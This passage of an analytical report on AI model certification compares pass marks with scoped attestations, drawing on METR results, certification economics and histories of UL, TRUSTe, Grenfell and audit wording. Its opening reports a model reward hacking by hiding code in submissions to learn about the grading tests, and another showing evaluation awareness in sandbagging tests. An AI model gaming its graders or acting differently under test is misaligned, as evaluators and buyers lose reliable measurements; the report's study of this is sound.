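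Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded reward hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the tests that would grade it. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

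| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a certifier passed every model with an estimated time horizon below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual method and fail under both alternatives. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude more broadly, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

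Test conditions can make a score less reassuring without changing it. In Apollo Research's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task, which would be an easy pass. But OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of *evaluation awareness* (recognising that it was being tested) in 52% of the samples where high scores might block its release, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. This gives readers a reason to doubt that the result would carry over to ordinary use, although it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would have behaved differently if it had suspected nothing. A pass mark would omit this evidence of evaluation awareness.

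A result can also depend on whether the model has to succeed once or every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related questions.

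The drop was much larger for weaker models. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All 12 scored at least 98.5% under a lenient rule that gave credit for succeeding at least once in several tries, but their scores under the strict rule ranged from 19% to 92%. A certifier who used the lenient rule with a pass mark of 95% would pass all 12, although some are far less dependable than others.

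These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in a trial. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text might see fewer failures. Even so, small error rates add up in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time, if errors are independent.

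If certifiers keep the budget, the scoring rule and the number of tries private, a developer can look for a certifier whose conditions suit its model, and buyers won't notice.

### Why a certifier might disclose very little

Readers can work out whether a model passed from the full report and the pass mark, but they can't reconstruct the report from the pass. The report therefore contains at least as much information as the pass, and readers can ignore the parts they don't need. However, the report is only useful if somebody produces it and somebody else reads it.

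According to a well-known argument in economics, sellers would disclose the quality of their products without being forced to. Asseyer and Weksler trace this "unraveling" argument to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their products for free, and buyers assume that silent sellers have average products. Every seller with an above-average product then gains by disclosing. The average quality among the silent sellers falls, so the best of those who remain have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent.

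Disclosure is rarely free, though, and sellers may have to go through a certifier with interests of its own. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the money at stake.

Suppose, for example, that products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, spread evenly over that range. Each seller knows what its product is worth, but buyers don't. The certifier tests every product honestly and fails only the worst few. Buyers will then pay about $50 for a certified product, since nearly all products are certified, and almost nothing for an uncertified one. Every seller whose product passes will therefore pay up to nearly $50 for the mark, even though buyers learn almost nothing from it.

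If the certifier published exact values, its income would fall from nearly $50 per product on the market to $12.50. Its best fee would be $25, and only sellers whose products were worth at least $50 would pay it. A seller whose product was worth exactly $50 would keep $25 after the fee, the same as the average value of an uncertified product.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) later modeled sellers who choose how good to make their products. In that model, a certifier raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed, and the certifier's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. So a commercial certifier won't necessarily sell an almost meaningless mark, but it can have a reason to. Buyers of certified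 AI products could check for this by asking what share of applicants fail, though a low share might also mean that weak products never apply.

### How coarse grades can inform buyers better

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) makes a stronger case for pass marks, because its certifier wants only to make buyers' estimates of quality as accurate as possible, not to make a profit. Even this certifier may inform buyers better by withholding exact scores. Certification is voluntary and takes time and effort, so a seller with a mediocre product won't apply if the result is a public grade of mediocre.

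In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly over a range, which can be rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Suppose that going through certification is as bad for a seller as losing 40 points of perceived quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers with products of 80 or above apply. A seller with a product of 80 is left with 40 after certification, the same as without it, because buyers assume an uncertified product is average for the range from 0 to 80. A seller with a product of 60 would be left with only 20, so they don't apply.

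If the certifier instead publishes only whether a product scores above 50, buyers assume a quality of 75 for a pass and 25 otherwise. The 50-point gap exceeds the cost of 40, so every seller above 50 applies, including the one whose product scores 60. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives middling products a plain pass and publishes exact scores for the best.

| What the certifier publishes | Share of products certified | Buyers' typical error, in points |
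|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 29 |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 21 |
| A pass above 50 | Top 50% | 14 |
| A pass from 40 to 80, exact scores above | Top 60% | 10 |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error, the measure Harbaugh and Rasmusen use. The pass mark informs buyers better than exact scores because they gain more from learning about products between 50 and 80 than they lose from vaguer information about the best ones.

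The conclusion depends heavily on the cost. At a cost of 10 points, 80% of sellers would accept exact scores, and the typical error would be about 3 points, compared with 14 for the pass mark. The typical errors are equal at a cost of about 31 points. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that either a pass mark or an honors scheme is at least as informative as any other scheme in their model. As the cost approaches zero, the best scheme publishes exact scores for nearly everyone. They also show that when most products are good, exact grading can attract no applicants at costs where a pass mark would still attract some.

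Product labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels. They also found five compulsory labels, all of which did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances shows each appliance's energy use and expected running cost.

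There is good evidence against the alternative explanation, that buyers can't cope with detail and need a simple grade. In 2005, Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the exact figures on EnergyGuide labels with a star rating. Harbaugh and Rasmusen report that the agency ran its own tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact energy costs. However, a yearly cost in dollars is much easier to understand than a success rate in an unfamiliar harness.

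The argument for coarse grades is strongest when the evaluator needs the developer to provide access to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the model's raw reasoning. A developer that expects a mediocre score might refuse if the exact score would be published, and the public would learn nothing. The argument is much weaker for models that anyone can use. METR didn't need DeepSeek's or Alibaba's cooperation to evaluate their models. A law that made evaluation compulsory would also remove most of the reason to hide exact scores.

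Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier measures quality perfectly, while METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20. Their sellers also know how good their products are before applying, but an AI developer may pay for an outside evaluation because it doesn't know whether its system has a dangerous ability. Harbaugh and Rasmusen acknowledge that when firms are unsure of their own quality, it can be important to reveal which ones applied and failed. A scheme that publishes only passes would hide the failures.

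Their argument supports withholding only the exact score, because buyers in the model still know which quality the certifier measures and how high the pass mark is. An AI evaluator could likewise publish the claim, version, method and threshold, and withhold only the margin by which the system passed. A "Certified Safe AI" seal omits the first four as well, which is more secrecy than a reluctant developer would need to take part.

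## What does the history of certification marks show?

For more than a century, certifiers have had to decide how much to print on a mark. Some marks have lasted, and others have ended up in front of a regulator or a public inquiry. Some of the failures occurred because people read too much into an accurate result, and others because the testing was careless or dishonest, which more careful wording would not have fixed.

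### Underwriters Laboratories

Today's UL marks come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began by testing for insurers, who lose money when buildings burn. Its founder, William Merrill, inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. He then opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and funding from two insurance bodies, and signed UL's first test report in March 1894. According to Designing Buildings' *Underwriters Laboratories UL*, UL published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 and started its label service in 1906. By then, it had been testing products for about 12 years.

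UL tests representative samples of a product against specific criteria, usually one of its own published standards. A product that meets UL's requirements for its type can carry the *Listing Mark*. The *Classification Mark* can be much narrower, covering only a specific risk such as fire or shock, performance under specified conditions, or compliance with a particular code or outside standard. The mark includes a qualifying statement chosen by UL. A wall panel might be classified "as to surface burning characteristics" only, and an architect who reads those words knows not to infer anything about its strength.

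The Listing Mark and the Classification Mark are both verdicts, but the Classification Mark is close to a scoped attestation because its main limit is printed next to the verdict. The reader has to look up the standard to learn what a Listing Mark covers.

Professionals often use certification marks to answer a fairly narrow question. A UL column in IAEI Magazine, *UL’s New Enhanced Certification Mark*, says that designers, architects and code authorities have relied on the marks for over 100 years to determine whether products comply with building and electrical codes. Others interpret the marks more broadly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay on independent checks for AI, describes the UL mark on a toaster as an indicator that the product "has been evaluated to be safe", which is a broader claim than that samples of the toaster met a standard.

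UL also checks products after the first test. UL Solutions sends field engineers to factories to examine products, and takes samples from the factory or the open market for further testing. If they find serious discrepancies, the manufacturer may have to remove the mark or stop making products that carry it. UL tells users that only products that physically bear the mark are Listed, so manufacturers can't rely on an entry in its database. UL itself answers to the US workplace safety regulator, which recognises it as a testing laboratory with a stated scope, as OSHA's *UL LLC* records.

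The latest reform made the label's wording less specific. In 2013 UL launched an enhanced mark with the word "Certified", which covers both Listed and Classified products, according to UL Solutions' *UL's Enhanced Certification Mark*. Manufacturers can choose a version with a QR code that links to more information about the certification. The older marks remain valid, but a shopper can't tell from the word "Certified" alone which kind of certification a product has.

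Most of this account comes from UL, which has a stake in it. Inspectors have used the marks for a century, which is good evidence that the marks help them but doesn't show how many fires or shocks the marks have prevented.

### The Good Housekeeping seal

*Good Housekeeping*, an American women's magazine, set up an Experiment Station in 1900 and began testing household products in 1902. Manufacturers paid for the tests. Strach and Russell (2003) report in *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval* that the magazine introduced a seal in 1909 with the words "Tested and Approved by the Good Housekeeping Institute". Under a separate scheme, the magazine promised refunds to readers who bought unsatisfactory goods through its advertisements.

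The early testing seems to have been strict. The magazine reportedly turned away $196,000 of $240,000 in advertising during the Institute's first year, because it wouldn't advertise products the Institute hadn't approved. But the two schemes became harder to tell apart. In 1929 the magazine added a red star to the seal to show that a product was also advertised in its pages, and so came with the refund promise.

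In August 1939 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the publisher of misleading readers with its seals, its guarantees and exaggerated advertisements. One advertisement claimed that a medicine would destroy the "pimple germ" in sixty seconds. The FTC found that the magazine's guarantee had in practice covered only a product's physical construction and chemical composition, though readers had been led to expect products to do what the advertisements promised.

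Readers also thought that every product advertised in the magazine had a seal, according to the complaints summarised in Time's *Tested & Not Approved*. Advertisers used the phrase "guaranteed by Good Housekeeping as advertised therein", but printed the last three words so small or blurred that hardly anyone could read them. One exhibit at the hearings, a Polish ham that burst open and emptied the courtroom with its smell, had been advertised in the magazine but never approved for a seal.

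The case produced more than 8,000 pages of testimony. In May 1941 the FTC ordered the magazine to state the limits of its guarantee "clearly, conspicuously and explicitly". Consumers Union, which ran its own product tests, considered this far too mild and headlined its report "Crime without Punishment". The magazine also had grounds for complaint, because the FTC's leading witnesses included the publisher of one rival and the editor of another, and both rivals had run ads for some of the same products.

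*Good Housekeeping* changed the seal's wording from "tested and approved" to a promise of a refund or replacement if the product was defective or not as advertised. It also stopped giving the seal to products that didn't advertise in the magazine. The new wording was more precise, but Strach and Russell conclude from later research and anecdotal evidence that people still treated the seal as something like a certification. In a 1975 study in Delaware, 98% of consumers recognised it, more than recognised any other mark in the study, including UL's.

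The refund promise did have one practical advantage over a description of the tests, since a reader whose new iron broke could claim her money back without knowing what the Institute had checked.

According to the FTC, Norden Laboratories, which sold a serum for hog cholera, agreed in a later settlement to use the word "certified" only if it identified the certifier, the certifier was competent to know that the certified facts were true, and it disclosed any connection between the certifier and the seller. None of these conditions required the label to state what the certifier had checked.

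### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe, founded in 1996, sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. It originally required only that a site have a privacy policy, and later added other requirements, such as disclosing how the site used personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that sites largely certified their own practices and that TRUSTe relied heavily on user complaints to catch violations.

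TRUSTe said its seals marked "companies that adhere to TRUSTe's strict privacy principles", as quoted in Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?*. Critics replied that a company needed a privacy policy for the seal, but not necessarily a good one. Ordinary users probably didn't follow this argument. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, thought they took the seal as a general sign of good business practice.

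Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust by comparing TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave each web form its own email address, and counted the messages that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

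He also looked at BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal with a similar maximum fee but stricter checks. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
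| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was an extreme case of adverse selection, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A user who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

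One innocent explanation is that companies with the seal ran more complicated sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant. It also persisted when he controlled for a site's popularity and type.

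The result for BBBOnLine is much less certain. Only three of 287 sites were bad, so the true rate could be as high as 3%, which is worse than the rate for sites without the seal. None of Edelman's regression estimates for BBBOnLine is statistically significant, and the one for complicated sites has the wrong sign. The scheme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants.

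Edelman expected TRUSTe's membership to get worse over time, as less reputable companies took advantage of the reputation early members had built. He found that the share of untrustworthy members rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover TRUSTe's whole membership, whereas the 5.4% figure covers only its most popular sites. Edelman didn't know how the sites had behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that any site untrustworthy at the time of his study had always been so.

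TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe said two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left the programme, and a database error had put a third on the list. The fourth, which made tracking software, was still certified, but TRUSTe's existing seal didn't cover software.

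The disagreement arose partly because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or whether its downloads contained adware, while Edelman's ratings depended on both. A site could therefore fail his test and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. One reader replied on TRUSTe's blog that he couldn't find this "scope" anywhere on its website. He could have learned it from the seal itself if the seal had read "covers this website's data policy; does not cover its emails or software."

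In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out its promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

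The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. It also required TRUSTe to keep more detailed records about its certifications under a children's privacy law. The settlement did not address the broad impression the seal gave. TRUSTe's claim that it recertified every member each year was narrow enough for anyone with access to the files to check, and according to the FTC it was false.

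### Windows 2000 and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A buyer has to read two parts of an evaluation together. The *protection profile* lists the security requirements for a type of product, and the *Evaluation Assurance Level* (EAL), from 1 to 7, grades how confident a buyer can be that the product meets them.

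In October 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 after three years of effort and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 achieves Common Criteria security certification* (2002). An independent laboratory run by the contractor SAIC had evaluated the software against the Controlled Access Protection Profile and had also evaluated features beyond it, such as file encryption.

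The profile stated its limits. It assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and addressed "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It was not meant for systems needing protection from determined, well-funded attackers, and did not fully cover malicious developers or administrators. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out that the profile applied to networked computers only if the whole network was under the same constraints and in a single management domain. An office computer connected to the internet would not meet that condition.

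A press release gave a different impression with the line "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation", which survives in a mailing-list post by Jim Hughes (2002). The claim had some basis. Microsoft's *Overview* explains that levels 5 to 7 are for products built with specialised security engineering, which makes EAL4 the highest level suited to ordinary commercial software. It also acknowledges that a certified product can still have security vulnerabilities. But few readers of the press release would have guessed that there were three higher levels, or that the evaluation assumed friendly users.

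The best-known critique came from Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he argued that an assurance level means nothing to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements. If a customer needed software that always paints the screen black, Shapiro could write software that very reliably paints it red and get it evaluated at EAL4. The certificate would be correct but useless to the customer. He translated the profile's assumptions into advice for Windows users: don't connect to the internet, don't use email, and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely.

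Shapiro also attacked EAL4 itself. He compared it to an audit that checks whether the paperwork is there but not whether the numbers are right, and said that evaluators didn't have to examine the software at all. This seems too harsh, since the official description that Hughes quoted includes analysis of part of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people kept citing Shapiro's essay while misunderstanding what an assurance level means.

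Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, and he conceded that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems. His first argument still holds up, because anyone can check it against the profile's text. He later suggested a reason for the gap between the small print and the publicity. In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), he wrote that the Common Criteria community was worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult, and so tended towards "grade inflation" when describing the levels.

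Three years later, Microsoft was still presenting these results in much the same way. When Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 also reached EAL4, the company's blog post *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* called the result "a measure of how secure" they were. TaoSecurity again reminded readers of the same assumptions.

### The Grenfell Tower certificates

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The fire spread quickly mainly because of the cladding, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). The cladding panels had 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The French company Arconic sold them as Reynobond 55 PE.

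Builders can rivet such panels flat to a frame or fold them into trays called *cassettes*, which hang on hidden rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. Arconic's fire tests and the certificate it later obtained covered only panels that a fabricator had already prepared for one of these methods. The Inquiry saw no evidence that anyone had tested the material to British or European fire standards in the flat form in which it left the factory.

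Arconic also relied on tests of other products. In 1997 a British laboratory had tested an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE, and expressly limited its results to the specimens tested. The newer panel, Reynobond 55 PE, had a different core and coatings. In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues that the old certificate didn't cover it. He admitted that the company had given customers certificates for the wrong products to see whether that would keep them happy.

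In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body for the construction industry, issued a certificate for Reynobond 55 PE panels. Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor, Harley, in April 2014 to support the use of the panels on Grenfell Tower. Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

Even professional readers gave the certificates a great deal of weight. Contractors and building control officers told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that they had trusted products because of their BBA certificates (Heath, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*). The Inquiry concluded that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool".

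The tower's insulation, Celotex RS5000, had a certificate from a different body, Local Authority Building Control. Celotex had tested it as part of a complete wall on a test rig, so a pass could cover only walls built the same way. A Celotex employee, Jonathan Roper, admitted helping to manipulate the test by adding fire-resisting boards to the rig. He also accepted that the company's sales language had ended up in an official-looking certificate, which would influence whether building control officers considered the product suitable for buildings above 18 metres. Roper agreed this was "intentional, deliberate and dishonest", according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate*. Celotex gave the certificate to Harley, and the officer who approved the finished tower said he had viewed it.

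The Inquiry found that the tower's outer walls had not complied with the Building Regulations because they didn't adequately resist the spread of fire. It recommended that a new construction regulator take over issuing product certificates and include all the supporting test results with them. Manufacturers would also have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, which would make it harder for them to show only the tests that went well.

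### Which failures would a narrower statement have prevented?

Each of the four troubled marks had some problems that came from reading it too broadly and some that did not.

| Mark | Problems a narrower statement could reduce | Problems it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Good Housekeeping | Readers expected products to do whatever the advertisements promised | The FTC wanted the magazine to test more thoroughly |
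| TRUSTe | Users took a privacy seal as a sign of good conduct in general | TRUSTe relied on sites' own accounts and missed over 1,000 annual reviews |
| Windows 2000 | The headline gave the assurance level without the assumptions about users and networks | The requirements were too weak for a computer on the internet |
| Grenfell | Buyers took results for particular panels and walls as approval of the product | Celotex manipulated a test, and Arconic handed out certificates for other products |

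The middle column makes the problem look easier to fix than it is, because in three of the four cases somebody had already written down the limits. The 1997 fire report said its results applied only to the specimens tested, the Windows profile described the users it assumed, and *Good Housekeeping*'s advertisers printed their qualifying phrase in tiny letters. Sellers then passed on the favourable part without the limits. Evaluators can expect developers to do the same with a careful report, unless the limits are part of whatever developers are allowed to quote.

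UL's Classification Mark includes the qualifying statement in the mark itself. *Good Housekeeping* did something similar after 1941, when it put its refund promise inside the seal, but much of the public still understood the seal as it had before. By then the magazine had used the seal for 32 years to tell people that products were "tested and approved". An evaluator introducing a new mark might have more success by including the limits from the start.

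Most of the other problems seem to depend less on whether the tested company pays the certifier than on whether the certifier suffers when it approves something bad. Companies also pay for the successful marks, as manufacturers do for UL certification. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged similar fees, and BBBOnLine's members look no worse than other sites, although the evidence is thin. TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for each one it refused, and it told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. UL has more to lose, since its marks would be worth much less to manufacturers if inspectors stopped accepting them.

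Scoped attestations don't remove this incentive. An evaluator who wants repeat business can write an accurate statement about an easy test, such as one that uses only English requests with no follow-up. Readers who know enough can at least see that the test was easy.

Poor enforcement affects a dated statement less than a seal, because the statement promises less. "We tested version 3.1 in May" stays true even if the evaluator never looks at the product again. A seal that stays on a website implies that somebody is still checking, so TRUSTe's missed reviews made its seal misleading even for sites that hadn't changed. With a dated statement, however, customers have to notice when it no longer applies and ask for a new test, whereas UL does the checking for them by visiting factories.

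Neither form of reporting protects much against fraud. A list of every layer on Celotex's rig might have exposed the extra boards, but only if the person writing the list knew about them and was honest. Precise product names are more useful. Southgate could see that the 1997 certificate was for a different panel because the certificate named the panel, and a careful customer could have noticed too.

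UL's record is the best evidence in favour of simple marks, but its success also depended on written standards, checks on products after certification and the power to withdraw the mark. Inspectors gave manufacturers a strong reason to apply, whereas websites could easily do without BBBOnLine's seal or choose a less demanding one.

AI evaluators can't yet do everything that product certifiers do. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that no hard standards exist for what counts as sufficient testing. Fathom also notes that a physical product generally behaves the same way from day to day, while developers keep updating AI systems. UL can buy a toaster from a shop and compare it with the one it tested. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be to retest the version customers are using, without telling the developer in advance, and withdraw the mark if the result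 had changed.

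## How do accountants separate narrow findings from overall opinions?

Accountants sell both narrow findings and overall opinions, and their professional standards require different wording for each so that readers can tell them apart. The wording took more than a century to develop, and readers still misunderstand it.

### From "we certify" to "in our opinion"

Early auditors did whatever checks the client asked for. Their reports varied in length and in how informative they were, according to *Accounting History and the Rise of Civilization, Volume II*, which singles out the 1902 report on U.S. Steel as particularly thorough about its procedures. Americans called these reports certificates. Readers could easily take that word as a guarantee, although an auditor who checks a sample of transactions can't guarantee the rest.

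In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented much of its inventory. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses. The accountants' institute then set up a committee on auditing procedure. During the twentieth century, American auditors also began issuing opinions instead of certificates, and offering "reasonable" assurance instead of implying absolute assurance.

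Auditors also began to spell out their role in their reports. An older US standard report, reproduced by the PCAOB (which regulates the auditors of US listed companies), identifies the financial statements and dates that the audit covered. Under its wording, management is responsible for the statements and the auditor only for an opinion on them. Britain's first standard report, from 1980, was much shorter. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, points out that readers could see at a glance whether the auditor had any reservations. Each extra paragraph about scope makes reservations a little harder to spot.

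A modern auditor with no serious objections gives a "clean" opinion. In the sample published by eCampusOntario, the auditor writes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under international accounting standards. "Material" means large enough to influence a reader's decisions. The opinion is broad, but it is limited to one company's accounts for one period, judged against a named set of standards.

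Many people take a clean opinion as a promise that nobody has committed fraud and that the company won't fail. Accountants call the difference between this belief and what the opinion covers the *expectation gap*. A company that loses money every month can get a clean opinion if it reports the losses accurately. Auditors look for fraud large enough to distort the accounts, but managers who forge documents and coach witnesses can deceive them.

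Clearer wording can close only part of this gap. It can correct readers who expect the impossible, but it can't help when the rules require too little of auditors or when auditors don't follow them. McKesson & Robbins' investors could reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked that the inventory existed.

### The three products

Accountants now offer three main services for checking someone else's information. The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) describes the American versions, which differ in how much evidence the accountant gathers and what the accountant concludes from it.

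| Product | What the accountant does | Characteristic wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable assurance**, from an audit or "examination" | Gathers enough evidence for a positive opinion | "In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly..." |
| **Limited assurance**, from a "review" | Gathers less evidence and gives a more cautious conclusion | "Nothing came to our attention that caused us to believe..." that the accounts are wrong |
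| **Agreed-upon procedures** | Carries out a list of checks and gives no conclusion | "We inspected 37 contracts and found..." |

The wording for limited assurance is the easiest to misread, because its value depends on how thoroughly the accountant checked. An accountant who had checked very little could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. The PCAOB's *AT Section 201* therefore bans the phrase from reports on agreed-upon procedures. An accountant asked to inspect a sample of shipping documents for dates after 31 December should instead write that none of the documents in the sample had a later date.

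American accountants class all three products as "attestation" engagements, including agreed-upon procedures, which end without a conclusion and which ISO and IEC would not call an attestation. Agreed-upon procedures are the closest thing in accounting to a scoped attestation.

The international rules for this work are in *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. The accountant and the client first agree on the checks, and the client acknowledges that they suit the purpose. The accountant then performs the checks and reports the result of each, including any exceptions. The report must also state that the accountant gives no opinion, that the accountant doesn't vouch for the choice of checks, and that further checks might have turned up other matters.

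In one of the IAASB's model reports, an accountant obtains a list of 125 purchasing contracts and identifies 37 worth more than $25,000. The company's policy requires at least three approved contractors to bid for each of these. The accountant finds that 36 contracts met the rule and one, worth $65,000, did not. Management blames an emergency, and the accountant reports this as management's explanation without commenting on whether it is a good excuse.

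The standard also warns against "we certify" and "we verify", because readers may take them as an opinion. It accepts verbs such as "compare", "inspect" and "recalculate", but treats "test" and "evaluate" as too vague unless the accountant specifies the nature and extent of the work. "Model M passed independent cyber safety testing" would fall well short of this requirement because it doesn't describe what the testing involved.

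Even if the report would be worded accurately, the standard forbids an accountant from taking a job when they know of facts suggesting that the checks are wrong for their purpose. One warning sign is that somebody chose the checks to bias readers' decisions. AI evaluators could easily adopt this rule. It would stop an evaluator from knowingly signing a precise report on an irrelevant test, though it would not catch a badly chosen test that the evaluator sincerely believed in.

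### Why outsiders weren't supposed to read the narrow reports

For decades, accountants restricted reports on agreed-upon procedures to the parties who had agreed to the checks. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020) explains that the old international rule existed because other people wouldn't know why the parties had chosen those checks and might misinterpret the results.

Suppose a bank asks an evaluator to send Larkspur 400 phishing requests in English, because the bank's own staff have already tested it in Spanish. The bank knows why the report leaves out Spanish, but a second bank that reads the report might assume that the evaluator considered Spanish and saw no need to test it. The second bank would then be wrong about what it could rely on, even though every sentence in the report was true.

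Under the American PCAOB standard, the named parties take responsibility for whether the checks are sufficient, since they best understand their own needs. They also accept the risk that they might misunderstand findings the accountant has reported correctly. The accountant should ordinarily get an acknowledgement from each of them, but someone who finds the report online has not agreed to these terms.

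The restriction later became impractical because clients often had to give reports to funders, regulators and others who had not signed the contract. The IAASB also found its rule unclear about who counted as a party, and it dropped the mandatory restriction for contracts agreed from January 2022. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the US standards for most work outside listed-company audits, made a similar change for reports dated from July 2021. A landlord can now hire an accountant to check the maintenance costs that tenants share, and give the report to every tenant without first asking each one to approve the checks. But the report must warn that the checks may not cover everything a reader cares about, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

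Neither change was based on a finding that outsiders had become better at reading these reports. The IAASB still lists an elevated risk of misinterpretation as a reason to restrict a report. A draft disclaimer said that the work was not "a reasonable or limited assurance engagement", and the IAASB shortened this to "not an assurance engagement" because readers might not understand the longer phrase.

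This history is strong evidence against the idea that precise wording is enough to prevent misunderstanding. It shows that experienced accountants feared misunderstanding, though it doesn't measure what readers believed. Accountants also had another motive for restricting the reports, since fewer readers probably meant fewer lawsuits. But for decades they refused to let clients show the reports to as many people as possible, even though they had a commercial reason to allow it.

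### Adding detail to a clean opinion

Auditors have also approached the problem from the other direction, by adding specific findings to an overall verdict. Since 2019, the auditors of large US listed companies have had to report *critical audit matters*, and the rule reached most other listed companies at the end of 2020. A matter qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- The auditor discussed it, or had to discuss it, with the company's audit committee.
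- It relates to accounts or disclosures that are material.
- It involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor.

For each critical audit matter, the auditor must explain why it counts as one and how the audit dealt with it, and point to the relevant part of the accounts. If a company has bought a rival, for example, the auditor might describe how hard it was to check the value of the rival's brand. The opinion is still a pass or a fail, and a critical audit matter doesn't make a pass partial.

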